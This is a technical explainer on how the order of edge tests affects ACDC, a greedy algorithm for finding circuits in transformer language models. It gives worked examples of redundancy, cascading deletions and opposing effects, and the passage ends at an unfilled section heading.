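# Order dependence in ACDC's greedy edge pruning

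## Circuits, edges and patching: what the reader needs first

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is an algorithm that searches a trained language model for the part that performs a particular task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) to automate a search that researchers had been doing by hand. The algorithm starts with the whole model, tests the connections between its components one at a time, and permanently deletes each connection whose removal changes the model's output by less than a chosen amount. The remaining connections are the result. The search is greedy, meaning that it decides whether to keep each connection when it tests it and never revisits the decision. A greedy search can be order-dependent, which means that two runs on the same model with the same settings may return different results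 if they test the connections in different orders.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. They look for circuits, which are subgraphs of the model's components and connections that each account for its behaviour on one task. This definition requires a graph of the model, and the obvious graph is not the useful one for a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

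### The transformer as a graph

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers favour for its modest size, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

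In the obvious drawing each layer feeds the next, and a component in layer 2 can reach layer 11 only through everything in between. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put the same arithmetic in a form that suits analysis better. Every component reads its input from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output back to that total. The stream does no processing of its own. At any depth it is the sum of the token's initial vector (its embedding) and the outputs of all earlier components, so that for a component $v$

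$$\text{input}(v) = \text{embedding} + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \text{output}(u).$$

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Elhage and colleagues largely absorb into the weights. Each term of the sum is an edge, a connection that carries one component's output into a later component's input. Heads in layer 2 and layer 10 each contribute their own term to the input of the MLP in layer 11. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no edges between them, but every component has an edge to every later one and to the final output. The components whose outputs feed $v$ are its parents. In GPT-2 small, the parents of the last MLP include nearly every other component.

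Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, an experimenter can change one term in it without affecting other uses of the same output. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, give the example of MLP 10, the second-last MLP in GPT-2 small (the numbering starts at zero). Its output goes to the heads of layer 11, to MLP 11 and directly to the model's output. Overwriting MLP 10 changes what all three receive. To measure its direct effect, an experimenter can overwrite only the edge from MLP 10 to the model's output, so that layer 11 still receives what it normally would.

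Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. They can treat a head as a single node, or split its input into the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and the values, which determine what it copies from there. With that split, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Researchers can also use separate nodes for each token position, as those who found one of the circuits below did. Conmy and colleagues mostly left positions undivided to save time, so a head that does two different jobs at two positions appears in their graphs as one node.

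### Clean and corrupted prompts

The simplest way to delete an edge is zero ablation, which removes the edge's term from the sum by replacing what it carries with zeros. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the average size of what they receive, and then the zeros disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the results of zero ablation noisy in *Interpretability in the Wild* and used averages over a set of related sentences instead.

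ACDC usually takes the replacement value from a run of the model on a second, corrupted prompt. The original, clean prompt brings out the behaviour. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary". The corrupted prompt has the same grammatical form but lacks the information that settles the answer, for instance because the two people who go to the store and the one who gives the drink are now three different people. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every component's output, then runs it on the clean prompt with the edge under test carrying its stored, corrupted value. If the prediction hardly changes, the edge was carrying little information that distinguishes the two prompts. Overwriting activations in this way is called activation patching, and this variety of it is called resample ablation or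 interchange ablation.

Conmy and colleagues prefer resample ablation because more interpretability projects have used it. They also cite a 2022 argument by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that zeros and averages both take the model too far from the activations it could actually have. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares patching methods in models of up to 6 billion parameters and reports that different methods can lead to different interpretability results. It also presents evidence that some kinds of corruption push a model outside its normal range, but describes that evidence as tentative. Its experiments patched clean values into a corrupted run, the reverse of what ACDC does.

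Resample ablation can also miss edges, because it only detects information that differs between the two prompts. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Some parts of these circuits used only the position of a token, which is the same in both prompts, and ACDC could not find them until the researchers scrambled the positions in the corrupted prompt. Even then, ACDC did poorly on both programs with resample ablation, but it recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation. An edge can therefore be missing because of the ablation method rather than the order of the tests.

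### Measuring the change in the output

To decide whether a prediction has "hardly moved", ACDC needs a number. It normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities $P$ of the full model and the probabilities $Q$ of the pruned one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. ACDC averages it over all prompts in the dataset.

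As an invented example, suppose the full model gives the right name a probability of 0.70, the wrong name 0.10 and all other tokens together 0.20. Suppose also that four edges each slightly support the right name, and that removing any one of them shifts 0.02 of probability from the right name to the wrong one, regardless of which others have been removed.

| Edges removed | Right name | Wrong name | Other tokens | KL divergence from the full model (nats) |
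|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| one | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.0021 |
| two | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.0075 |
| three | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.0157 |
| four | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.0262 |

The second row comes from 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.68) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.12), which is 0.0203 − 0.0182; the other tokens keep their probability and add nothing. Each removal shifts the prediction by the same amount, but the first adds about 0.002 nats and the fourth about 0.010, because an equal shift adds more KL divergence when the pruned model's prediction is already further from the original.

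Researchers who look for circuits by hand more often use the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers. It is easy to interpret, but a pruned model can overshoot it. When Conmy and colleagues tried maximising the logit difference with an early version of ACDC, it ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, against a reference value of 3.55. They note that trying to match the full model's logit difference makes ACDC's results depend more on the order of the tests, because the same component can look dispensable when the difference is too high and necessary when it is too low. KL divergence cannot overshoot, and it doesn't require specifying the right answer beforehand.

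### Three tasks and their hand-found circuits

The sentence about Mary and John belongs to a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, made up of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some of these heads detect that John has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from him, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which push against the right answer, and eight backup name movers, which normally do something else and copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' examples. The task is still used as a benchmark, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026)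 reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small.

The greater-than task also uses GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour two-digit endings above 32. For the corrupted prompt, Hanna and colleagues change the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost any ending valid. Their circuit contains seven attention heads in the middle and later layers and the last four MLPs. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. With everything outside the circuit running on the corrupted prompt, the model kept 89.5% of its original score.

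For the docstring task, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak used a much smaller transformer, with four attention layers and no MLPs, trained on English text and Python code. The prompt is a Python function followed by its documentation. In one example, the function takes the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape and option. The documentation has described state and then size, and the next line opens with ":param", so the model should continue with "shape". The corrupted prompts have random argument names. Heimersheim and Janiak described a circuit of eight heads in 2023. Some heads pass information from a token to its neighbours. One is an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. Two heads in the last layer then copy the chosen argument name to the output.

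Conmy and colleagues evaluate ACDC by comparing its results with these circuits, which they partly had to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLPs, so Conmy and colleagues connected every MLP to the heads of the IOI circuit, and joined each head of one class to each head of any class linked with it. In the greater-than circuit, they left out many edges into the queries of the middle-layer heads, since these would have made up more than half of the total, and kept only those from the early MLPs. Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested which edges mattered in the docstring circuit but lacked the software to test them. Conmy and colleagues concede that the hand-found circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones, so if ACDC drops an edge that one of them contains, the hand-found circuit may be wrong. Wang and colleagues had already found evidence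 of gaps in the IOI circuit. For some sets of heads, removing the set from both the circuit and the full model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 for the intact model.

### The problem

ACDC tests each edge by removing it from the graph left by earlier deletions, in which the deleted edges still carry corrupted values, and always compares the output with that of the full model. The result of a test therefore depends on everything deleted before it, even when edges do not interact. With a threshold of 0.01 nats, ACDC would delete the first three of the table's four edges that it tested and keep the last, though all four have the same effect. Interactions between edges make the dependence stronger. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads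 took over the copying. An edge from a backup head may therefore seem unimportant while the name movers are intact and important once they are gone. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the problem with an OR gate, a component that responds if either of its two inputs is present. Corrupting one input in an otherwise clean run changes nothing, whichever input is tried first, because the other is still clean.

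## The pruning loop and where order enters it

Conmy and colleagues write ACDC as two nested loops, one over the model's components and one over the edges that enter each component. The user supplies the full graph $G$, a set of clean prompts with a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold $\tau > 0$. ACDC then works on a current graph $H$ as follows:

1. Set $H$ equal to $G$.
2. Sort the components in reverse topological order, so that the output comes first and each component comes after everything it feeds.
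3. Take the next component $v$ in this order and go through its parents one at a time.
4. For each parent $w$, remove the edge $w \to v$ on trial, and call the resulting graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
5. If the removal passes the test below, replace $H$ with $H_{\text{new}}$, which deletes the edge for good. Otherwise put the edge back.
6. After the last component, return $H$.

The test in step 5 is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau.$$

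The corrupted values on deleted edges come from a single run of the unmodified model before the loop starts, so they stay the same throughout. The values on surviving edges change, because a component that has lost some of its incoming edges computes its output from a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. The full model did not produce this output on either prompt. Every later test uses these changed values, so earlier deletions affect later ones.

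### What the rule limits

The rule compares two divergences, both measured from the full model. If removing an edge brings the pruned model closer to the full one, the difference is negative and so below any positive threshold. ACDC always deletes such an edge, however large its effect. Conmy and colleagues also tried a rule that deletes an edge only if the divergence changes by less than $\tau$ in either direction, which would keep an edge whose removal greatly reduces the divergence. On the IOI task, this rule was much worse at recovering the circuit that had been found by hand.

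The ACDC paper's appendix on metrics contains a sign error that matters to anyone reimplementing the algorithm from the paper. The appendix generalises the pruning rule to any metric $F$ that should be low, and gives the condition for removing an edge as $F(H) - F(H_{\text{new}}) < \tau$. The difference should be $F(H_{\text{new}}) - F(H)$. With KL divergence as $F$, the printed condition would delete every edge whose removal increases the divergence.

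The rule limits how much each deletion may add to the divergence but does not limit the total. In the earlier example of four equal edges, the successive removals add 0.0021, 0.0054, 0.0082 and 0.0105 nats. A threshold of 0.01 allows the first three, which together leave the pruned model 0.0157 nats from the full one, more than the threshold.

In the same example, ACDC keeps all four edges at $\tau = 0.002$ and deletes all four at $\tau = 0.011$, whatever order it tests them in. It deletes one edge at $\tau = 0.005$ and three at $\tau = 0.01$. At these two thresholds, the order changes which edges ACDC deletes but not how many. An edge that is missing under every order is missing because of the threshold, the metric or the corrupted prompts.

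Averaging over prompts can also push an edge's measured effect below the threshold. The IOI experiments used 50 prompts. Suppose removing an edge raises the divergence by 0.15 nats on one prompt and has no effect on the other 49. The average rises by 0.003 nats, so ACDC would remove the edge at a threshold of 0.00398, one of the values Conmy and colleagues used.

Because the search is greedy, ACDC never restores a deleted edge that later turns out to have been needed. It also doesn't retest an edge it kept, even if later deletions have made that edge useless.

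### What the graph fixes and what the user chooses

The graph constrains the order in which the outer loop visits components. If a head in layer 7 feeds a head in layer 9, ACDC must finish with the layer 9 head first, so it tests the edges leaving a component before the edges entering it. This follows the practice of researchers who search by hand, who usually start at the output, find the edges into it that matter, and then do the same for the components those edges come from.

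Even the outer loop's order is not fully fixed, because heads in the same layer have no edges between them and the sort can put them in any sequence. The same is true of the queries, keys and values of a single head when the graph treats them as separate nodes. The sequence can still affect the result, because deleting edges at one node changes the graph in which ACDC tests the next.

Nothing in the graph determines the order in which the inner loop tests a component's parents. Conmy and colleagues call this order a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the user picks. In GPT-2 small, the output has 157 parents (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs), which ACDC can test in 157! orders, or about $10^{278}$. Even if the user always goes from the last layer to the first and shuffles only the heads inside each layer, there are $(12!)^{12}$ possible orders, or about $10^{104}$, for the parents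 of this one node.

In their main text, Conmy and colleagues state that their experiments went from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. They add that the parent order affected the results in one case, described in their appendix on induction, a task in which the model continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. For that task they used a transformer with two layers of eight heads. They still went from the last layer to the first, but tested the heads in increasing order, from 1.0 to 1.7 and then from 0.0 to 0.7 (head 1.7 is head 7 in layer 1). They report that this was important for better results.

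It is unclear which order is ACDC's default. Decreasing order appears to be the default, with induction as an exception, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes increasing order as the default of the 2023 work. The README of *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, the code repository that accompanies the ACDC paper, directs users to the script `acdc/main.py` and does not mention a parent order. Later code built on the library does not resolve the question either. The experiment class in *edge attribution patching* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) has named settings for the threshold, the metric and the type of ablation, but none for the order. It calls the library's step function until no component is left, using the library's order unless the user passes an extra argument. Two researchers could therefore both report running ACDC "with default settings" at the same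 threshold and mean opposite orders.

Head numbers are arbitrary, so they give no principled reason to prefer one order over the other. Heads in a layer run in parallel, and the model adds up their outputs. Swapping the weights of heads 3 and 8 in the same layer therefore changes their labels but not the function the model computes. Chen and colleagues similarly observe that neither theory nor experiment gives any reason to treat head indices as meaningful. They test ACDC by keeping the layers in reverse topological order and varying the order of the heads within each layer. If the circuit changes, it depends partly on how the model's developers happened to number the heads.

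Testing parents in later layers first in the inner loop is also a choice, but it has some justification, because a parent in a late layer is closer to the component it feeds and has fewer other routes to the output. There is no comparable argument for testing head 11 before head 0.

### How one deletion spreads

Deleting edges near the output can lead ACDC to remove many more edges upstream. In GPT-2 small, a head in the last layer feeds only the last MLP and the output. If ACDC deletes both of those edges, nothing the head computes can reach the output, so removing any edge into the head changes the KL divergence by exactly zero. That is below every positive threshold, so when the outer loop reaches the head, ACDC removes all 432 of its incoming edges. The head has 144 parents, each with separate edges to its queries, keys and values.

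The removals continue backwards through the graph. A component that reached the output only through this head now has no outgoing edges, so its incoming edges are also removed when ACDC visits it. Because the results of these later tests are known in advance, an implementation can skip them to save time.

Each deletion in such a cascade is correct in itself, because a disconnected head's inputs are irrelevant. But if the head should have stayed, everything that worked only through it is also missing, and each of those edges counts as a separate miss in a comparison with a hand-found circuit. Cascades also explain why a small change in the order can have a large effect. Suppose two heads can do the same job, so the model needs only one of them. ACDC deletes the edge from whichever head it tests first, keeps the other, and then explores only the components behind the head it kept. If the two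 heads draw on different earlier components, swapping two neighbouring tests at the output can change the circuit all the way back to the embedding.

A similar effect on the input side can make ACDC keep useless edges. Suppose a head matters, so ACDC keeps its edge to the output. ACDC then tests the edges from the head's parents, finds that removing any one of them adds less than $\tau$, and may delete them all in turn. The head now receives only corrupted values, so it produces its corrupted output, and its edge to the output carries the same value as if ACDC had deleted it. That edge is now useless, but ACDC has already tested it and does not go back.

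In their main IOI run, which used a threshold of 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues removed leftovers of this kind by deleting every edge not on a directed path from the input. They note that this leaves the computation unchanged because the deleted edges carry corrupted activations. With zero ablation, the same clean-up could change the computation, because a component whose inputs are all zero can still produce a nonzero output from its bias terms, which are constants it adds regardless of its input. Deleting the edge that carries this output would replace it with zeros.

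### What the threshold guarantees about the whole circuit

Although the rule limits only single steps, adding up the steps gives a limit on the total. Let $H_0 = G$ be the full graph and $H_k$ the graph after the $k$-th deletion. Edges that ACDC keeps leave the graph as it was, so only deletions count. The full model has zero divergence from itself, and the divergence after $n$ deletions is therefore the sum of all the rises along the way:

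$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_k) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{k-1}) \Big] < n\tau.$$

For every order, model and task, the final divergence is below the threshold times the number of deleted edges, but this bound is too loose to be useful for a graph of realistic size. In one of the IOI runs, at $\tau = 0.00398$, ACDC deleted 32,480 of 32,923 edges and kept 443, so the bound is 32,480 × 0.00398, or about 129 nats. For comparison, a model that ignored the prompt and gave the same probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would be at most ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8 nats from the full model. The hand-found IOI circuit, as Conmy and colleagues reconstructed it, is 0.44 nats away. Guaranteeing 0.44 nats through this bound after as many deletions would require a threshold of about 0.000014, almost 300 times lower than in that run.

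In practice the divergence stays well below the bound. On the docstring task, whose graph has 1,377 edges, a run at $\tau = 0.005$ kept 258 edges. The bound for its 1,119 deletions is 5.6 nats, and the reported divergence was 0.33. A run at $\tau = 0.095$ kept 34 edges, with a bound of about 128 nats and a reported divergence of 1.2. In the first run the average deletion added about 0.0003 nats, far less than the 0.005 allowed. The average is low partly because deletions in a cascade add nothing and deletions that bring the model closer to the original subtract from the sum.

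Still, the reported divergences are about 66 times the threshold in one run and 13 times in the other, so a threshold such as $\tau = 0.005$ is a poor estimate of the circuit's error. The threshold alone does not determine the error, which has to be measured on the finished circuit. Two pruning orders at the same threshold may end with different errors.

### When one pass is enough

A search that never retests the edges it kept may return a circuit with edges that it could still delete. There is a simple case in which this cannot happen. Write $L(H)$ for the loss of a graph, here its KL divergence from the full model, and suppose that two conditions hold:

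- Removing edges never lowers the loss. If $H'$ is a subgraph of $H$, then $L(H') \geq L(H)$.
- The rule caps the total loss. The search deletes an edge exactly when $L(H_{\text{new}}) < \tau$.

Then a single pass, in any order, returns a circuit from which no edge can be removed without breaking the cap. To see this, let $H^*$ be the final circuit and $e$ any edge in it. When the search tested $e$, the current graph $H_e$ contained all of $H^*$, because the graph only shrinks. The search kept $e$, so the loss of $H_e$ without $e$ was at least $\tau$. Now $H^*$ without $e$ is a subgraph of $H_e$ without $e$, and by the first condition its loss is at least as high:

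$$L(H^* \setminus e) \;\geq\; L(H_e \setminus e) \;\geq\; \tau.$$

Removing several edges at once does not help either, because the result is a subgraph of $H^* \setminus e$ for each removed edge $e$. A second pass would therefore delete nothing.

This result does not remove order dependence. If the loss is capped at 0.01 nats in the earlier four-edge example, the search deletes the first two edges it tests and keeps the other two, because removing two gives a loss of 0.0075 and removing three gives 0.0157. The order determines which of six possible pairs it returns. All six are minimal in the sense just proved and have the same loss. In general, a different order might also find a minimal circuit with fewer edges.

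ACDC meets neither condition. Its rule limits the increase in KL divergence at each step rather than the total increase, and removing an edge can lower the KL divergence. Two invented cases, each with two edges $a$ and $b$, show that failing either condition can leave a removable edge in place. The entries are KL divergences from the full model in nats.

| Case | Nothing removed | $a$ removed | $b$ removed | Both removed |
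|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping effects | 0 | 0.0120 | 0.0080 | 0.0140 |
| Opposing effects | 0 | 0.0157 | 0.0026 | 0.0075 |

When effects overlap, removing an edge never lowers the loss, so the order dependence comes only from ACDC's rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and ACDC tests $a$ first. Removing $a$ would add 0.012 to the loss, so ACDC keeps it. Removing $b$ adds 0.008, so ACDC removes it. Removing $a$ would now add only 0.006, which is below the threshold, but ACDC does not test $a$ again. If it had tested $b$ first, it would have removed both edges, so here the order changes the circuit's size as well as which edges it contains.

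When the effects oppose each other, $a$ supports the right answer and $b$ works against it. With the same starting probabilities as before, removing $a$ moves 0.06 of probability from the right name to the wrong one, and removing $b$ moves 0.02 the other way. If ACDC tests $a$ first, it keeps $a$ and deletes $b$. Removing $a$ would then leave a total divergence of only 0.0075, because deleting $b$ partly offsets the effect of removing $a$. So $a$ has become removable, and it would also have become removable under a cap on total divergence.

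Opposing effects occur in real models. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small reduce the logit of the correct name, and the small docstring model seems to contain something similar. Its full graph has a mean logit difference of 0.48 between right and wrong completions, whereas the 258 edges that ACDC kept at $\tau = 0.005$ reach 0.58, so the deleted edges had, on balance, been lowering the difference.

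A second pass under ACDC's own rule would remove nothing if deleting other edges never reduced the divergence that removing an edge adds. An edge that added at least $\tau$ when ACDC tested it would then still add at least $\tau$ at the end. This requirement is stricter than the first condition above. The divergence starts at zero and cannot be negative, so no first removal can lower it, and under this requirement no later removal can either. The four equal edges meet the requirement, since each removal adds more divergence than the one before. Any chain of edges can violate it, however. Removing a head's edge to the output may add a lot of divergence while the head receives clean inputs, but it adds none once ACDC has deleted those inputs. Such violations produce the leftover edges in the IOI run.

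"Minimal" has another meaning in this literature, and a circuit can be minimal in one sense but not the other. Under the definition in Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, a component $v$ belongs in a circuit $C$ if removing $v$ makes a large difference after some set $K$ of other components has been removed. In the proof above, an edge must matter while the rest of the circuit is in place. If a circuit has two interchangeable parts, each matters once the other is gone, so both belong under Bau Lab's definition. But either can be removed while the other remains, so the circuit fails the single-edge criterion, and a search for a circuit that meets this criterion has to discard one of them.

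## How edges that matter jointly are discarded

Two interchangeable parts of a circuit are the simplest case of edges that matter together but not individually. ACDC can also discard edges that each contribute a little to the same effect, and edges whose effects cancel. Lowering the threshold makes ACDC keep the edges in only some of these cases.

Reverse topological order limits where joint effects can arise. When ACDC tests the edges into a component $v$, it has not yet removed any edge into $v$'s parents, so every parent still produces the same output as in the full model. The input to $v$ is a sum of fixed terms, each either clean or corrupted, and deleting one edge does not change the value another carries. Two edges into $v$ can therefore interact only after these terms are added, whether in $v$ itself, in later components, or in the metric. If $v$ is the model's output, they can interact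 in little more than a final normalisation, the conversion of scores into probabilities, and the KL divergence.

### Redundant inputs

In an appendix, Conmy and colleagues build a tiny transformer to show that ACDC cannot find both inputs of an OR gate. It has one layer, with two attention heads and an MLP, and each component passes on a single number. Both heads output 1, whatever the prompt. The MLP receives the heads' outputs $x$ and $y$ and computes

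$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others alone. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and 0 if neither does. With zero ablation, ACDC deleted the edge from the head it tested first, because the other head kept the MLP's output at 1. It then kept the remaining edge.

To put numbers on this, suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 when at least one input is present and 0.5 when neither is, with the rest going to a single wrong answer. Removing the first input adds nothing to the KL divergence. Removing the second adds

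$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

ACDC returns a circuit with whichever of heads $a$ and $b$ it tests second. The two possible circuits have the same number of edges and a divergence of zero, so neither measure distinguishes them. Because ACDC removes edges one at a time, it loses one edge in every order, and the order determines only which one.

Adjusting the threshold doesn't help. Any positive threshold up to 0.368 gives the result just described, and any higher one deletes both edges. With more than two redundant inputs, only the last one tested survives, so if ten inputs are tested in random order, each has a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Removing edges in pairs would reveal a two-input gate, but the IOI graph of 32,923 edges has about 542 million pairs, and a three-input gate would still be missed.

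Other methods do no better on the toy gate. Conmy and colleagues tried HISP, which ranks heads by an importance score computed from gradients, and it found neither input. Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the model's components, found one input and several superfluous nodes. Scoring each edge by its effect on the intact model would also miss both inputs, because deleting either one alone has no effect, although deleting both has an effect of 0.368 nats. ACDC at least keeps the gate working, because it tests each edge on the pruned graph. Conmy and colleagues write that the problem has many easy fixes, but they consider it more important to explain real language models, where they find it less clear which improvements would help.

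Redundancy in a trained model may be only partial. Suppose removing either input lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.88, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. The first removal increases the KL divergence by 0.002 nats. At a threshold of 0.01, ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first, but at 0.001 it keeps both in either order. If a missing edge reappears at a lower threshold, it was therefore not perfectly redundant.

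Redundancy can also depend on the prompts. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, imagines two neurons that feed a component that predicts country names. One neuron detects geographical terms and the other political terms. If every prompt contains both kinds of term, either neuron alone may suffice. A more varied dataset, with some prompts containing only one kind, would require both neurons, and ACDC could then keep both without any change to the order or the threshold.

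### When one cause stands in for another

Philosophers of causation call an effect overdetermined if it has several simultaneous causes, each sufficient by itself. Mueller uses a standard example: Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. The OR gate has this structure. In preemption, by contrast, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. Billy's rock does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed.

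Mueller classifies the backup heads of the IOI circuit as a case of preemption, and concludes that ablation would find the primary cause but not the backup, unless the experimenter removed the primary first. However, removing a whole component reveals the primary cause only if the backup replaces it imperfectly or not at all, because a perfect replacement would leave the output unchanged.

In ACDC the backup may well fail to respond, because the algorithm removes single edges. Suppose a primary head and a later backup head both feed a component $v$, and the backup is inactive as long as it receives the primary's output. When ACDC removes the edge from the primary to $v$, the backup still receives the primary's output and stays inactive. With the probabilities used above, this removal changes the metric by the full 0.368 nats, so ACDC keeps the edge. Removing the backup's edge to $v$ doesn't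 change the metric, so ACDC deletes that edge. Reordering the parents of $v$ doesn't change the resulting circuit. ACDC tests the edges leaving a component before the edges entering it, so the backup still receives the primary's output when ACDC tests the backup's edge to $v$.

The order matters again if the switch from one source to the other happens inside $v$. For example, an attention head might read from its usual source when that source is available and from a second source otherwise. Removing either edge alone then doesn't change the output, so ACDC keeps whichever edge it tests last, as with an OR gate. But here one of the two possible circuits is a worse explanation. If ACDC tests the edge from the usual source first, it removes that edge and keeps the one from the second source, which contributes nothing when the full model runs normally.

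Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although redundancy in a looser sense is common. He expects that several causes of one effect will often add up, so each can be discovered by its measurable contribution. This is too optimistic for a method that applies a threshold to each contribution, because a measurable contribution can still fall below the threshold.

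### Many small effects in the same direction

In the earlier four-edge example, each equal shift added more KL divergence than the one before. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the total shift in the prediction. Let $S$ be the combined shift from all edges deleted so far, and let the divergence be $cS^2$ for some constant $c$. Deleting another edge, which shifts the prediction by $s$, then adds

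$$c(S+s)^2 - cS^2 = c(s^2 + 2Ss).$$

The term $cs^2$ is how much the metric would increase if ACDC removed the edge from the intact model. The term $2cSs$ comes from earlier deletions. It makes the increase larger if those deletions shifted the prediction in the same direction as removing this edge does, and smaller if they shifted it in the opposite direction.

Suppose ten edges have $s = 1$ and $c = 0.001$, so that removing any one of them alone adds 0.001 nats of divergence. Removing them one after another would add 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011 nats for the first six. At a threshold of 0.01, ACDC deletes the first five edges it tests and keeps the other five, for a total divergence of 0.025 nats. If it tests the edges in reverse order, it keeps exactly the five it deleted before, so the two circuits share none of these edges. There are 252 possible sets of kept edges, and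 two random orders share on average only half of the five edges they keep.

Scoring every edge against the intact model would remove this order dependence, because each edge would always score 0.001. It would also delete all ten edges, for a loss of 0.1 nats. Testing on the pruned graph creates the order dependence but limits the loss to a quarter of that.

This protection depends on how finely the user divides the graph. If the user splits each of the ten edges into two with half the effect, removing one half alone adds 0.00025 nats, and even the twentieth removal adds only 39 × 0.00025, or 0.00975. ACDC then deletes all twenty at the same threshold, in any order, for a total of 0.1 nats. The threshold now causes the whole loss, whereas with the original ten edges ACDC deleted only some, and the order determined which.

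When the effects of removing edges add linearly, the threshold alone determines which edges are removed. Suppose removing any one of ten edges worsens the metric by 0.05, regardless of which others are already gone. A threshold of 0.06 then removes all ten in any order, worsening the metric by 0.5 in total, while a threshold of 0.04 keeps them all. The total loss at 0.06 is large and the edges matter jointly, but no order would have kept any of them.

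The formula also implies a bias towards edges that ACDC tests late. If earlier deletions have mostly pushed the prediction in one direction, $S$ is larger when ACDC tests a later edge whose deletion pushes the same way, so that edge is more likely to survive than an equally strong edge tested earlier. Since ACDC works backwards from the output, this favours edges near the input, provided that deleting them shifts the prediction as much as deleting edges near the output.

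### Opposing effects

When two edges push the prediction in opposite directions, deleting one can make deleting the other look harmless or even beneficial. Let $c = 0.01$ and the threshold be 0.03. Removing a helper, an edge that supports the right answer, shifts the prediction by −2, while removing a suppressor, an edge that works against the right answer, shifts it by +1.5. The table shows how much each removal adds to the loss when ACDC tests it.

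| Order of the tests | First test | Second test | Edges kept | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor, then helper | 0.0225: deleted | −0.0200: deleted | none | 0.0025 |
| Helper, then suppressor | 0.0400: kept | 0.0225: deleted | helper | 0.0225 |

If ACDC tests the suppressor first, it removes both edges. Removing the helper from the intact model would have raised the loss by 0.04, but once the suppressor is gone, removing the helper brings the prediction closer to the original. The resulting circuit scores better on standard measures of quality because it has fewer edges and a lower loss. But it is a worse account of the model, because it leaves out two components that each change the answer substantially.

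The order matters here only for thresholds above 0.0225 and up to 0.04. At or below 0.0225, ACDC keeps both edges whichever it tests first, and above 0.04 it deletes both. At 0.03, ACDC deletes the suppressor in either order because of the threshold, but the order determines whether it keeps the helper. The IOI results fit this pattern, since Conmy and colleagues recovered negative heads only at very small thresholds.

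The effects of the helper and the suppressor can cancel only on prompts where both act. The divergence on a single prompt is never negative, so if the helper acts on one half of the dataset and the suppressor on the other, averaging does not cancel their effects. A dataset in which they act on different prompts would remove this kind of order dependence.

Opposing effects can also make a search keep edges that even a second pass would not remove. Suppose the rule caps the total loss at 0.02. Removing the helper alone gives a loss of 0.04 and removing the suppressor alone gives 0.0225, so a search that tests one edge at a time keeps both, whichever it tests first. Removing them together gives a loss of only 0.0025, which is within the cap. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that for infinitely many combinations of model and faithfulness criterion, greedy search fails to reach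 a subset-minimal circuit, one from which no set of parts can be removed without violating the criterion.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

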